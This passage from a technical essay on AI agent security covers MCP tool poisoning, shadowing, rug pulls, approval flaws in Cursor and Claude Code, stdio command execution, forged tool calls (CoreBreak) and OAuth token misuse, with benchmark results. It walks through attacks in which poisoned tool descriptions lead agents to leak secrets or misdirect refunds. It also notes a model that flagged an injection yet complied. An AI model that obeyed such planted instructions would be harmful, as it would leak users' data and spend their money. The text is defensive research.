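Build records are used alongside trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts uploads from a project's registered build workflow and issues it a short-lived token. FutureSearch claims this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. It would have made the stolen PyPI credentials useless, but an attacker could have targeted the workflow instead, which is how TeamPCP got into Trivy. Willison (2026) summarizes a survey by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda of 18 attacks from 2024 and 2025. About five began with stolen long-lived credentials and five with phishing, while four exploited build workflows and three involved a maintainer handing over access to someone, as Collin did. GitHub plans to limit npm tokens to seven days, but a worm like Shai-Hulud can use a token within minutes of finding it. GitHub's plan to require a second proof of identity for publishing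 from a developer's machine would do more against such a worm.

Isolation limits what bad code can reach once it gets in. LiteLLM's founders are now separating their tests, security scans and releases, so that a compromised scanner has no access to publishing credentials. A developer can likewise install packages in a container, an enclosed environment without her personal files. Shai-Hulud could not have used an npm token kept outside the container. But isolation can't remove the authority a program needs to do its job. A container running LiteLLM must still hold the model providers' keys, and one running postmark-mcp must still be able to send email.

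The online shop would face the same limit. It could run its refund server in a container that holds only the payment company's key and connects only to the payment company. A malicious update to the package the server is built on could then steal nothing from the developers' laptops, but it could still use the key to send refunds of its own, without a ticket, a tool call or anything for the staff to approve. To prevent that, the shop would have to keep the key in a separate service that the package can't access and that checks each refund against the order before paying it.

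## Tool descriptions trusted after one approval

A malicious package does harm by running code, but an MCP server can also do harm through text, before the agent has called any of its tools. After the client lists the server's tools, the harness copies their names, descriptions and schemas, including any argument descriptions, into the model's context. The descriptions are ordinary prose, and Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP does not limit their length or content.

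A hostile ticket affects the model only if the agent reads it, whereas a tool description is usually in the context for every request, even requests unrelated to the tool. But only someone who controls a server can write its tool descriptions, while anyone can send the shop a ticket.

### Poisoning, shadowing and later changes

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer drew attention to the problem in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). They called it tool poisoning, in which someone places instructions for the model in a tool's description or other metadata.

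Suppose the shop connects its support agent to an outside company's server, which offers one tool, `track_parcel`. The tool's description covers what it does but also includes a false rule that tracking works only if the model puts the customer's whole record into an argument called `notes`. When a staff member asks where a customer's kettle is, the model looks up the customer and sends the record to the outside server along with the parcel number. The server returns the correct location, so the staff member has no reason to suspect anything.

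Invariant Labs tested this in the code editor Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the user's SSH key and a file of server settings, and to send both to the tool's server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments.

A description can also change how the model uses another server's tool, which Invariant Labs called shadowing. The attacker might write in the description of `track_parcel` that the shop now books refunds for damaged goods against a certain order, which is the attacker's own. When the staff member asks for a refund on the kettle, the model calls the shop's `issue_refund` with the attacker's order number. It never calls `track_parcel`, so only tools that the shop trusts appear in the log. In Invariant Labs' version, the description of the addition tool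 made the agent send every email to the attacker through a trusted server's email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. MCP's rule that servers should not be able to inspect each other doesn't prevent this, because all their descriptions are in the same context.

A malicious server can even offer its own tool called `issue_refund`. In the Model Context Protocol, tool names are supposed to be unique within a server, but not across servers. The specification recommends that clients combining several servers add an identifier to each tool name. It advises against using the server's name as that identifier, since two servers may have the same name.

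The description may also be harmless when the shop approves the server, then change a month later. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull. Under the protocol, a server that supports change notifications only "should" send one to clients that have requested them, so an attacker can leave it unsent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, says current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

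### An approval that remembers only the name

In a rug pull, the user approves one thing and the software applies the approval to another, because it recorded only a name. A server can keep its name while its address, code, descriptions or startup command change. An approval protects the user only against changes to the details the software recorded.

Cursor had a flaw of this kind in 2025. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) explains that the editor read a project's MCP configuration file each time the user opened the project. Each entry in the file has a name and a command that starts a server. Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry, but afterwards it checked only the name and ran whatever command the entry contained.

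An attacker could therefore add an entry with a harmless command to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command on the colleague's machine every time he opened the project, without asking for approval again. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as vulnerable. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or some way to write files on the victim's machine.

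The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests showed that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. The approval therefore covers the text of the entry, but still not what the text refers to. If the approved command runs a script, someone can change the script without changing the entry, and if the entry gives a remote server's address, the tools on that server can change.

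### MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured tool poisoning on a large scale for the first time. They wrote 1,348 test cases around 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its tool calls. The attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description.

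Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Success depended heavily on wording, and effective descriptions specified when to act, what to do and why it was supposedly necessary. Older tests had placed attack texts in tool results. When the team moved those texts into tool descriptions, almost none worked, so a model can look safe in one test and vulnerable in another.

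These models are now old, and the test did not execute the calls. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attributed to those models following instructions better. That pattern has not held for later models.

### A test that ran the tools

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested whether agent frameworks, which are ready-made libraries for building a harness, add any protection. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven of the configurations used a framework, and the other used OpenAI's programming interface directly.

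Each agent had an honest server, with five tools for handling files and web requests, and a malicious one. Its working folder contained a planted secret. The agent received a harmless request, and a web server belonging to the testers stood in for the attacker's and logged whatever arrived. Of the 9,720 combinations, 505 produced no verdict because of errors or because the framework didn't support the model. The rest came out as follows:

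| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the address without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the address | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| The attack failed | 7,102 | 77.1% |

The paper's headline success rate of 22.9% combines the first three rows. Counting only stolen secrets gives 2.8%, but that is probably too low. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The test version of that tool only recorded the call, but a real attacker's tool could have kept or forwarded anything the agent sent it. In another 290 runs, the agent read a planted file but sent nothing over the network.

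The frameworks made little difference overall. In nine configurations, including the one with no framework, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none checked descriptions for instructions or compared a description with its earlier version.

The exceptions had accidental causes. Pydantic AI, with an attack success rate of 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 scenarios before anything reached the model. AG2, at 4.6%, seldom completed the outgoing calls its models generated. Smolagents, at 34.4%, presents tools to the model as Python code. Five of the test programs kept the malicious tool when two names clashed, so their set-up favoured the attacker in those 14 scenarios. Although the other nine configurations had similar averages, the success rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5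 percentage points among them, so the choice of framework can matter a good deal to a team that has already chosen its model.

The choice of model mattered more. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. They succeeded less often against Anthropic's newer models than its older ones (1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5), but more often against Mistral's newer model (43.7% for Mistral Large 3, 21.6% for Mistral Large 2). In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model's output identified the text as a prompt injection, but the model still made the call.

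The low rates may overstate how resistant the models are. The scenarios were not adapted to each model, and they came from published techniques that developers may have used in training. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% of these runs, but Anthropic's own adaptive attacker succeeded in more than half of its coding scenarios against the same model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 3.6% here, but over 60% in MCPTox. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model did the same tasks without an attack, so some models may have looked resistant because they were poor at using tools.

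### Whose job it is to check

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls and not rely on "a notification the attacker controls". LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, said its library was supposed to pass on what the server sent. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took a similar view but promised to clarify its documentation.

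The maintainers are right that a notification from the attacker is worthless. Reviewing calls can also work, if the user sees the full arguments and knows what they should be. In the shadowing example, the staff member would have to notice that the refund's order number was not 88213.

Microsoft's answer makes sense for a server that the shop runs itself, but it makes less sense for `track_parcel`. The shop trusted the outside company to say where parcels are, and nobody at the shop decided to let it influence refunds. The software provides no way to set that limit, because once the shop approves the server, the server's text goes into the same context as everything else.

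The March 2025 MCP specification, which Glama (2025) reproduces, already said that clients should consider descriptions of tool behaviour untrusted unless they came from a trusted server, so Invariant Labs was not quite fair in writing that MCP's security model assumed tool descriptions were trustworthy. But it is hard to see how a client could act on the specification's advice, since the model has to read the description to use the tool.

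### Hints about what a tool does

The same revision of MCP introduced tool annotations, optional fields in which a server describes how a tool behaves. Besides a display title, there are four hints, each of them true or false:

| Hint | What it is about | Assumed if the server gives no value | What the opposite value lets a client do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It may change things | Skip the confirmation |
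| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something | They can | Leave out a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call is safe | It is not | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties | It does | Examine the results less closely |

These defaults follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, because clients treat a server that gives no hints with the most caution. A hint can therefore change a client's behaviour only by relaxing a check, which is what the operator of a malicious server would want.

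When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the specification's compromise, clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The documentation for MCP's TypeScript kit is closer to Hosmer's position. According to Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, clients should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

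In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers answered that hints are useful when a client already has a reason to trust the server. If the shop runs its own ticket server, for example, its agent could rely on the read-only hint and call `read_ticket` without asking each time. But the maintainers write that hints "aren't enforcement". A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so a guarantee has to come from network controls or from isolating the tool.

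This is a sensible answer, but it depends on clients distinguishing between servers. By the post's own account, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. In such a client, one approval covers the server's hints as well as its descriptions. A server that later turns malicious could mark a destructive tool as read-only and so remove the confirmation dialog that might have exposed it.

The maintainers also point out that each hint describes only one tool, so hints can't show the dangerous combinations that Willison described. An interest group has been looking at new annotations since April 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists as an open question whether tool results should have annotations too, and says the group can only recommend changes.

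### Pinning the definition

Invariant Labs recommended from the start that clients pin tool definitions, and ten days after its disclosure it released a scanner for poisoned and altered tools (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). With pinning, the client computes a hash of each tool's name, description, schema and annotations when the user approves the server, and again every time it fetches the tool list. If a hash has changed or a new tool has appeared, the client keeps that tool from the model until the user approves it. Each tool needs its own hash because a server may show different tools to users with different permissions.

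This reliably detects a rug pull in the description, even if the server doesn't announce the change. Nobody seems to have measured how well it works in daily use. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend it but leave testing to future work.

Honest servers change too, which complicates pinning. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined MCP's public registry in August 2026 and found 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, the identifiers stayed the same while the text or the destination changed, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registry name. The registry does not store tool definitions, so these figures don't show how often a pin would raise an alarm. If every routine rewording raised one, users would probably start approving changes without reading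 them. A client could help by showing the old and new text side by side.

Pinning also accepts whatever description it first records. Alfred and Bob (2026), who built a pinning check for their own servers, acknowledge in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* that it would record an already poisoned server as good. Even a description written in good faith may be wrong, and pinning it would preserve the error. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%, had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. About a quarter of the mismatches involved side effects that the description did not mention.

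A client can scan descriptions before the first approval, but this catches only some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only mentioned another tool on the same server, as helpful descriptions often do. The scanner missed attacks disguised as company policy, written in another language or delivered outside the description.

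The hash also covers only the tool's description, so the server's code can change without changing the hash. The line added to postmark-mcp was in its code, so pinning the description would not have caught it. The shop can pin the package as well, but only if the server runs on the shop's own machine.

Even a pinned package can start behaving differently. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began giving different responses although their versions were pinned. These changes were not necessarily attacks, but a hash of the tool definitions would not have detected them.

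Chen and colleagues propose checking a tool's behaviour directly. When the user approves a tool, their software records the tool's responses to a set of test requests. Later it sends a secret selection of the same requests and compares the answers, ignoring details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps. In a trial with an agent whose tools had been swapped for altered copies, the check cut the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16. Two altered tools passed every time because none of the test requests revealed the difference.

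The method also can't detect a server that answers correctly while copying the data elsewhere, as `track_parcel` does in the poisoning example. Each test is also a real call to the tool. Calling `track_parcel` for a few old parcels is harmless, but testing `issue_refund` would mean paying refunds, unless the payment company offers a test account. Even then, the server could behave well only in the test account.

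## Project files and messages that agent harnesses accept as their own

A client can identify the server that sent a tool description, but an agent harness may not be able to identify who wrote a settings file or a stored conversation. The harness treats a file as its own if it is in the expected folder, and messages as its own if they are in the expected format. An outsider who can write to the folder or imitate the format can therefore choose which programs the harness starts or which tools it runs.

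### What opening a folder can start

A software project usually contains settings for the tools that developers use on it, such as the command that builds the program or the list of MCP servers to start. Keeping these settings in the project saves a team work, because everyone who downloads the project gets the same set-up. But some tools run the commands in these settings as soon as someone opens the folder, even though that person may only want to read the code. Windows AutoRun once started programs from an inserted disc in much the same way.

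Git, the version-control system most projects use, had a flaw of this kind until April 2022 (CVE-2022-24765). Git looks in the current folder for a subfolder called `.git`, which holds the project's history and configuration. If there isn't one, it tries the folder above, and so on to the top of the disk. The configuration can name a program for Git to run. On a shared Windows computer, anyone could create a `.git` folder at the top of the disk, and Git would use its configuration when a colleague worked anywhere on that disk outside an existing repository. The colleague didn't have to type a Git command, because some command prompts and editors run Git automatically to show a project's status.

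Git's developers responded by making Git check who owns a repository. It now refuses to use one owned by another account unless the user has listed it in a setting called `safe.directory`. Git ignores that setting in the repository's own configuration, so an attacker can't mark his own repository as safe. The check also broke legitimate work, particularly automated builds in which one account downloads the code and another builds it. Within days, the developers added a way to turn the check off.

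Ownership is only a rough guide to who wrote a file. If a developer downloads a stranger's project as an archive and unpacks it, the files belong to her account and pass the check. Cloning the project, or copying it through Git, is safer because Git copies the project's files and history but not the sender's Git configuration.

Since 2021, Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code has had a feature called Workspace Trust. When a user opens a new folder, the editor asks whether she trusts the people who wrote its files. Until she says yes, she can read and edit the files, but the editor doesn't run the folder's tasks and turns off debugging, some settings and many extensions. Asking about the files' authors is better than asking who owns the folder, but someone who has just downloaded a stranger's project can hardly know whether to trust the stranger, and one yes lifts all these restrictions.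 Cursor, which is based on Visual Studio Code, shipped in 2025 with Workspace Trust turned off.

### Claude Code's trust dialog

Claude Code reads a project's settings from an ordinary file in the repository. Unlike Git's configuration, this file is copied when someone clones the project, and anyone who can get a change accepted into the project can alter it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways an attacker could use such a file against the person who opened the project. Anthropic had fixed all three before publication.

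One method used hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session, whatever the model decides. Claude Code first showed a dialog saying that it might execute files "with your permission". When the researchers clicked yes, a hook from the project ran immediately, without the confirmation that Claude Code required before the model ran a shell command. In August 2025 Anthropic made the dialog's warning clearer.

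The new dialog also covered MCP servers listed in the project's files, but Claude Code had settings that approved such servers automatically, and a project could turn them on in its own file. A project could therefore approve its own servers, a kind of self-approval Git had ruled out for `safe.directory`. In the researchers' test, the command ran while the dialog was still unanswered. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists version 1.0.111 as the first with a fix.

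The remaining flaw leaked the user's API key, the secret that gives access to her Anthropic account. A project could set the internet address to which Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code sent its first requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the dialog, so an attacker could collect the key even if she then refused. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, version 2.0.65 fixed this.

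GitHub rated the server flaw 8.7 out of 10 and the key flaw 5.3. The lower score may understate the harm to a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one developer's key gave access to files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic's service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers asked Claude to make a copy and downloaded that.

Both flaws came from acting on the project before the user had answered. So did an earlier one, in which Claude Code could run a project's plugins for the package manager Yarn too soon (MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025)). Anthropic could fix all three by making Claude Code wait for the answer. The hooks flaw was harder to fix fully because the user had answered without understanding what she was agreeing to. A clearer dialog helps, but a user who trusts a project still has to trust its hooks, and Donenfeld and Vanunu point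 out that reviewers rarely examine settings files as closely as code. An approval can also stay in force after the thing approved has changed, as in Cursor, which recorded only the name of what the user had approved.

### A command taken from the configuration

In MCP's local transport, called stdio, the client starts a program by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the program through its input and output. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called it a critical flaw that MCP's official development kits run any command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the client returns an error only after the command has run.

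The danger depends on who supplies the command. If the shop's developers write the command for their refund server into their own code, no outsider can change it. But some products let users supply it. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, let visitors configure a server without logging in, and OX Security found 915 copies of it on the public internet. The website of Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted local ones. OX altered a request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production servers.

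OX had contacted Anthropic in January. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that stdio servers are meant to work this way and that the design is "a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a further reply, in which Anthropic said there was no vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change".

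Anthropic is right about the transport itself, which is meant to start a program. Any function that starts programs will start a harmful one if someone gives it the command. MCP's maintainers openly wrote "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in their March 2026 meeting notes, which Cantina quotes, and MCP's security policy includes the warning that the transport "is not a sandbox".

One of OX's proposed repairs, a list of permitted commands, would achieve little. Flowise, another tool for building agents, had such a list, and in testing OX got past it in one step with a permitted command that can run other commands. OX's other suggestion, letting users choose only from complete commands that the developer wrote in advance, would be much stronger.

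Anthropic's argument about permission works only if the person giving permission owns the machine at risk. In Cursor, the owner of a laptop has to accept a change to its MCP configuration. On LangFlow, the user supplying the command could be a stranger to the machine's owner, so the user's permission didn't protect the owner. The argument also failed for Windsurf, a code editor whose agent could edit its MCP configuration. In OX's test, a planted instruction led the agent to add a server without showing the user the change, and the new server's command ran immediately. MCP requires clients to show the full command and get consent before one-click installation of a local server (Model Context Protocol), but that rule doesn't cover an agent that edits the configuration file directly.

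OX is also right that developers keep making this mistake. It lists ten affected products, only three of which had been patched when it published, and says it ran commands on six live platforms. When so many teams pass untrusted text to the same function, the function probably needs a clearer warning. OX suggested that developers should have to turn on a setting before the kits run arbitrary commands. But its example includes the setting even for an ordinary fixed command. If every local server needed it, developers would soon copy it without thinking.

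OX counts more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers as exposed, but these figures don't measure the danger, because a program with a fixed command isn't vulnerable however many people download it. OX also sells a product that detects the mistake. Anthropic can no longer change MCP alone, since it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware notes. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio, which leaves developers to do the checking.

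### Request fields that became program state

Programs also have state, which is what they remember about work in progress. A program is in trouble if callers can write to it. PHP, a language for building websites, once allowed this through a feature called `register_globals`. It turned every field in a visitor's request into a program variable of the same name. A programmer who wanted the customer's surname could simply use `$surname`. But suppose the shop's refund page contained this code:

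```php
if (password_is_correct()) {
    $is_staff = true;
}
if ($is_staff) {
    show_refund_page();
}
```

The programmer assumed that `$is_staff` would be empty unless the password was right. A visitor who added a field called `is_staff` to the request gave the variable a value before the first line ran, so he saw the refund page without a password. The programmer could have prevented this by adding a line at the start that set the variable to false, but nothing in normal use would have shown that this line was missing. PHP's developers turned the feature off by default in 2002 and removed it in 2012.

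Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, had a similar weakness. One line of code could copy all the fields a visitor submitted into a database record, which was convenient for long forms. But a record might also have fields that were not on the form, such as the user it belonged to, and a visitor could fill those in by adding them to the request. This is called mass assignment. Developers could list the permitted fields or exclude the sensitive ones, but if they did neither, Rails accepted every field.

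GitHub, which runs on Rails, lets users upload a public key so it can recognize them when they send code. In March 2012 a programmer named Egor Homakov submitted his own key with an extra field containing a Rails team member's user number. GitHub attached the key to that person's account, and Homakov used it to add a file to the Rails project. He had raised the problem with the Rails maintainers days earlier, and they had replied that securing an application was its developers' responsibility, much as Anthropic replied to OX. Since Rails 4, released in 2013, developers have had to name the fields a request may set.

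### Tool calls that no model made

Agent harnesses have a version of this problem because the message history they resend to the model often comes from the caller's browser or application. Along with text, this history contains structured blocks that record tool calls, their results and users' approvals, and some harnesses act on those blocks.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of such flaws under the name CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that software from AWS, Google and Vercel would run a tool without checking that a model had asked for it.

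AWS's flaw was in a ready-made harness it runs for customers in its AgentCore service. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the harness could skip the model and run the tool. A shortcut like this can be useful when a harness stops after the model asks for a tool but before the tool runs, but here the message came from the caller. If the shop's agent had run on this service, a trainee with access to it could have written a complete call to `issue_refund` for €4,000, and the harness would have executed it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the attacker had to be logged in and could use only the tools configured for that harness.

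The other products had different weaknesses:

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore's managed harness | A login | A tool call in the caller's last message | Rejects such calls before they reach the harness's loop |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), approvals | A way to add events to the session history | A forged approval from the user | Compares the approval with the recorded call |
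| Google's ADK, resumable mode | A way to submit events as a user | A tool call written by the user | Rejects tool calls in users' messages |
| Vercel's harnesses for Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | A request from any process that mentioned an approved program | Requires a one-time permission based on a call from the model |

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers mark a tool as needing a person's approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) explains that the kit did not check whether the approved tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed approval at all, or whether the approval matched an earlier call. An attacker who could write to the agent's history could therefore forge an approval for a call the model had never made. Google rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10, but how easily an attacker can write to the history depends on the application. A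 separate flaw in resumable mode, which developers have to turn on, has no CVE number. Google fixed both flaws in version 2.5.0, released on 16 July.

Vercel's software runs the coding agents Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and lets them call certain tools outside it. The software treated a request for such a tool as genuine if the command line of the requesting process contained the path of an approved helper program, which any process could include. A malicious package that the agent had installed in the sandbox could therefore fetch secrets or deploy software through those tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650* and *CVE-2026-64651*, the flaw affects only sessions on Linux with at least one outside tool. Vercel released the fixes on 10 July.

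AWS had fixed its own service by 31 July, but the shortcut remained in Strands, the open-source kit that the researchers say the service is based on. Someone proposed removing it in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. The Hacker News found the code still in place on 5 August, under a comment that reads "Skip model invocation if the latest message contains ToolUse." Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that customers were responsible for this behaviour.

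Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now tells developers to build the message history from their own application's data. For developers who must accept the history from callers, it provides code that removes tool calls from the end of the conversation. The code must repeat this until the last message contains no tool calls, because deleting one message can leave another with a tool call at the end.

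AWS can reasonably argue that a programming library may trust its input, since a developer who never lets callers write structured messages is not at risk. But if the researchers are right that AgentCore is based on the kit, AWS's own team put the kit behind a public interface without blocking the dangerous input. Outside developers know the code less well, so they will probably do the same, and some may miss a warning against it.

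### Why filters on the model can't help

A system prompt, training against prompt injection and a filter on the model's output take effect only when the model runs, and in several of the CoreBreak attacks it never ran. On a vulnerable harness, a model highly resistant to prompt injection would have given no more protection against a forged tool call than the least resistant one.

AWS's guide *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* says that content filters on the model can't reach data that flows elsewhere, and shows developers how to add checkpoints around tools. A checkpoint immediately before the tool could still catch a forged call, provided every route to the tool passes through it. But a filter that looks for harmful language would find none in an order number and an amount, so the shop would also need to check both against its records.

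How much damage CoreBreak could do depended on how much a company relied on its model. If the shop's payment server checked every refund itself, a forged call would have gained the trainee little. If the only safeguard was a system prompt telling the agent not to pay refunds for trainees, he might have persuaded the model to pay one even without the flaw, but the flaw made success certain. The public records don't establish whether anyone used these flaws against a real company, and Ingber and Ivgi have not released their attack code.

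### Recording where things came from

A correctly formatted tool call did not necessarily come from the model. Developers need to know the format to write software that uses it, so attackers know it too. A harness can be sure that the model made a call only if it records the call when the model's output arrives. Vercel's repaired software does this by creating a permission for each tool call it receives from the model. The permission covers only that tool with those exact arguments, works once, and soon expires. A request with a different amount or a second copy of the same request will fail.

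The same applies to the rest of the conversation. The harness can keep the history in storage that only it can write to. If the caller has to hold the history, the harness can sign each entry with a secret key so that the caller can't alter entries or make them up. Vercel's AI SDK 7 offers such signatures for approvals, but developers have to turn them on. The harness should treat anything else from the caller as ordinary user text.

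The Strands code removes tool calls from the last message, which is a much narrower fix. Strands Agents warns that forged tool results elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model. For example, a trainee could insert a false result from `lookup_customer` showing that order 88213 cost €4,000. The model would then run normally and, given that result, might reasonably decide to refund the full €4,000.

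The harness has to distinguish the user's own configuration from configuration that came with a project. A project's files can specify an MCP server, but approval to start it has to come from outside the project. Git applied this rule to `safe.directory` in 2022, and Anthropic's fix for CVE-2025-59536 applied it to Claude Code's MCP servers. A file's location doesn't always show where its settings came from. In the Windsurf attack, the new server was in the user's own configuration, but the instruction to add it came from a website. To detect this, the harness would have had to record that the agent made the change after reading that site.

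Such records show who made a request, but not whether it was a good one. If the text of ticket 4127 leads the model to refund the wrong order, the harness will correctly record that the model requested the refund.

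## Access tokens accepted without checking whom they were issued for

A harness can record which calls its model made, but the server that pays the refund doesn't receive that record. The server relies on the access token sent with the request, and unless it checks which service the token was issued for, it will accept a token issued for a different service.

### How a client gets a token

MCP's rules on tokens build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without telling it their password. Suppose the shop takes card payments through an outside company, which offers an MCP server for looking up and refunding payments. An employee wants her agent to use it. In OAuth's terms, her agent's software is the client, and the MCP server is the resource server, which holds what the client needs to access. An authorization server logs her in and issues an access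 token to the client.

The client sends her browser to the authorization server with the client's identifier, the requested permissions and a redirect address, where the browser should go afterwards. She logs in and sees a consent screen where she can allow the client to use her account. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it includes in every request to the MCP server.

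Someone who intercepted the code could try to exchange it. MCP therefore requires an extension called PKCE, in which the client makes up a secret before the login and sends the authorization server only a value computed from it. The client must later present the secret to exchange the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

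An access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. A token can name the service it is for, called its audience, just as a ticket names a particular cinema. A service that checks only that a token is genuine will accept tokens the same issuer made for other services, like an usher who lets in people with tickets for another cinema in the same chain.

### A token for the wrong server

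Suppose one login service issues the tokens for all the servers that the shop's agent uses, including the shop's refund server and the outside company's `track_parcel` server. Whenever the agent looks up a parcel, it sends the parcel server the staff member's genuine token. A dishonest operator of that server can send the token to the refund server and ask for a refund. The refund server checks that the login service issued the token, that it hasn't expired and that the staff member may issue refunds. All three checks pass, so the server pays the refund unless it also checks the token's audience.

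MCP now requires precautions from both the client and the server. When a client requests a token, it must name the intended server in the `resource` field, defined in the internet standard RFC 8707. An authorization server that supports the field limits the token to that server. The MCP server must reject any token that doesn't name it, unless it can confirm another way that the token is meant for it. The November 2025 rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) require clients to send the field even to authorization servers that don't support it. The field has no effect there, so the shop still depends on the refund server's own check.

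Some MCP servers mainly translate requests for an older service. The payment company's server, for example, might turn each tool call into a request to the company's existing programming interface, or API. The easiest way to build this is to forward the client's token to the API unchanged, called token passthrough. MCP forbids it. Passthrough works only if the MCP server accepts a token meant for the API, or the API accepts one meant for the MCP server, so one of them has to accept the token without checking its audience.

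Model Context Protocol gives practical reasons for the ban. A client with a token that the API accepts can call the API directly and bypass any limits the MCP server imposes. The API's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an attack harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the tokens found there to access the others.

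The MCP server must instead act as an OAuth client itself and obtain a separate token for the API. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) objected that the June 2025 specification banned passthrough without giving a standard way to get that second token, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The complaint is fair, because companies had to design that part themselves and some made serious mistakes.

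### One consent for every client

An MCP proxy server connects many clients to another service's API, but logs in to that service as a single OAuth client. Companies build proxies because their existing authorization servers require every client to be registered in advance, whereas a user may connect an MCP client to a server it has never used before. MCP initially addressed this with dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself and receives an identifier automatically. Few authorization servers allow this; Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that 27 of the 660 authorization endpoints it tested did (4%). A proxy avoids this problem by letting clients register with it, while using one fixed identifier with the existing authorization server.

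Suppose the payment company's MCP server works this way, and the company's authorization server knows it as `mcp-proxy`. An attacker can then get into the staff member's account as follows:

1. She connects her own agent. The authorization server asks whether `mcp-proxy` may use her account, she agrees, and the server stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the proxy and gives a redirect address on his website.
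3. He sends her a link that starts a login for his client.
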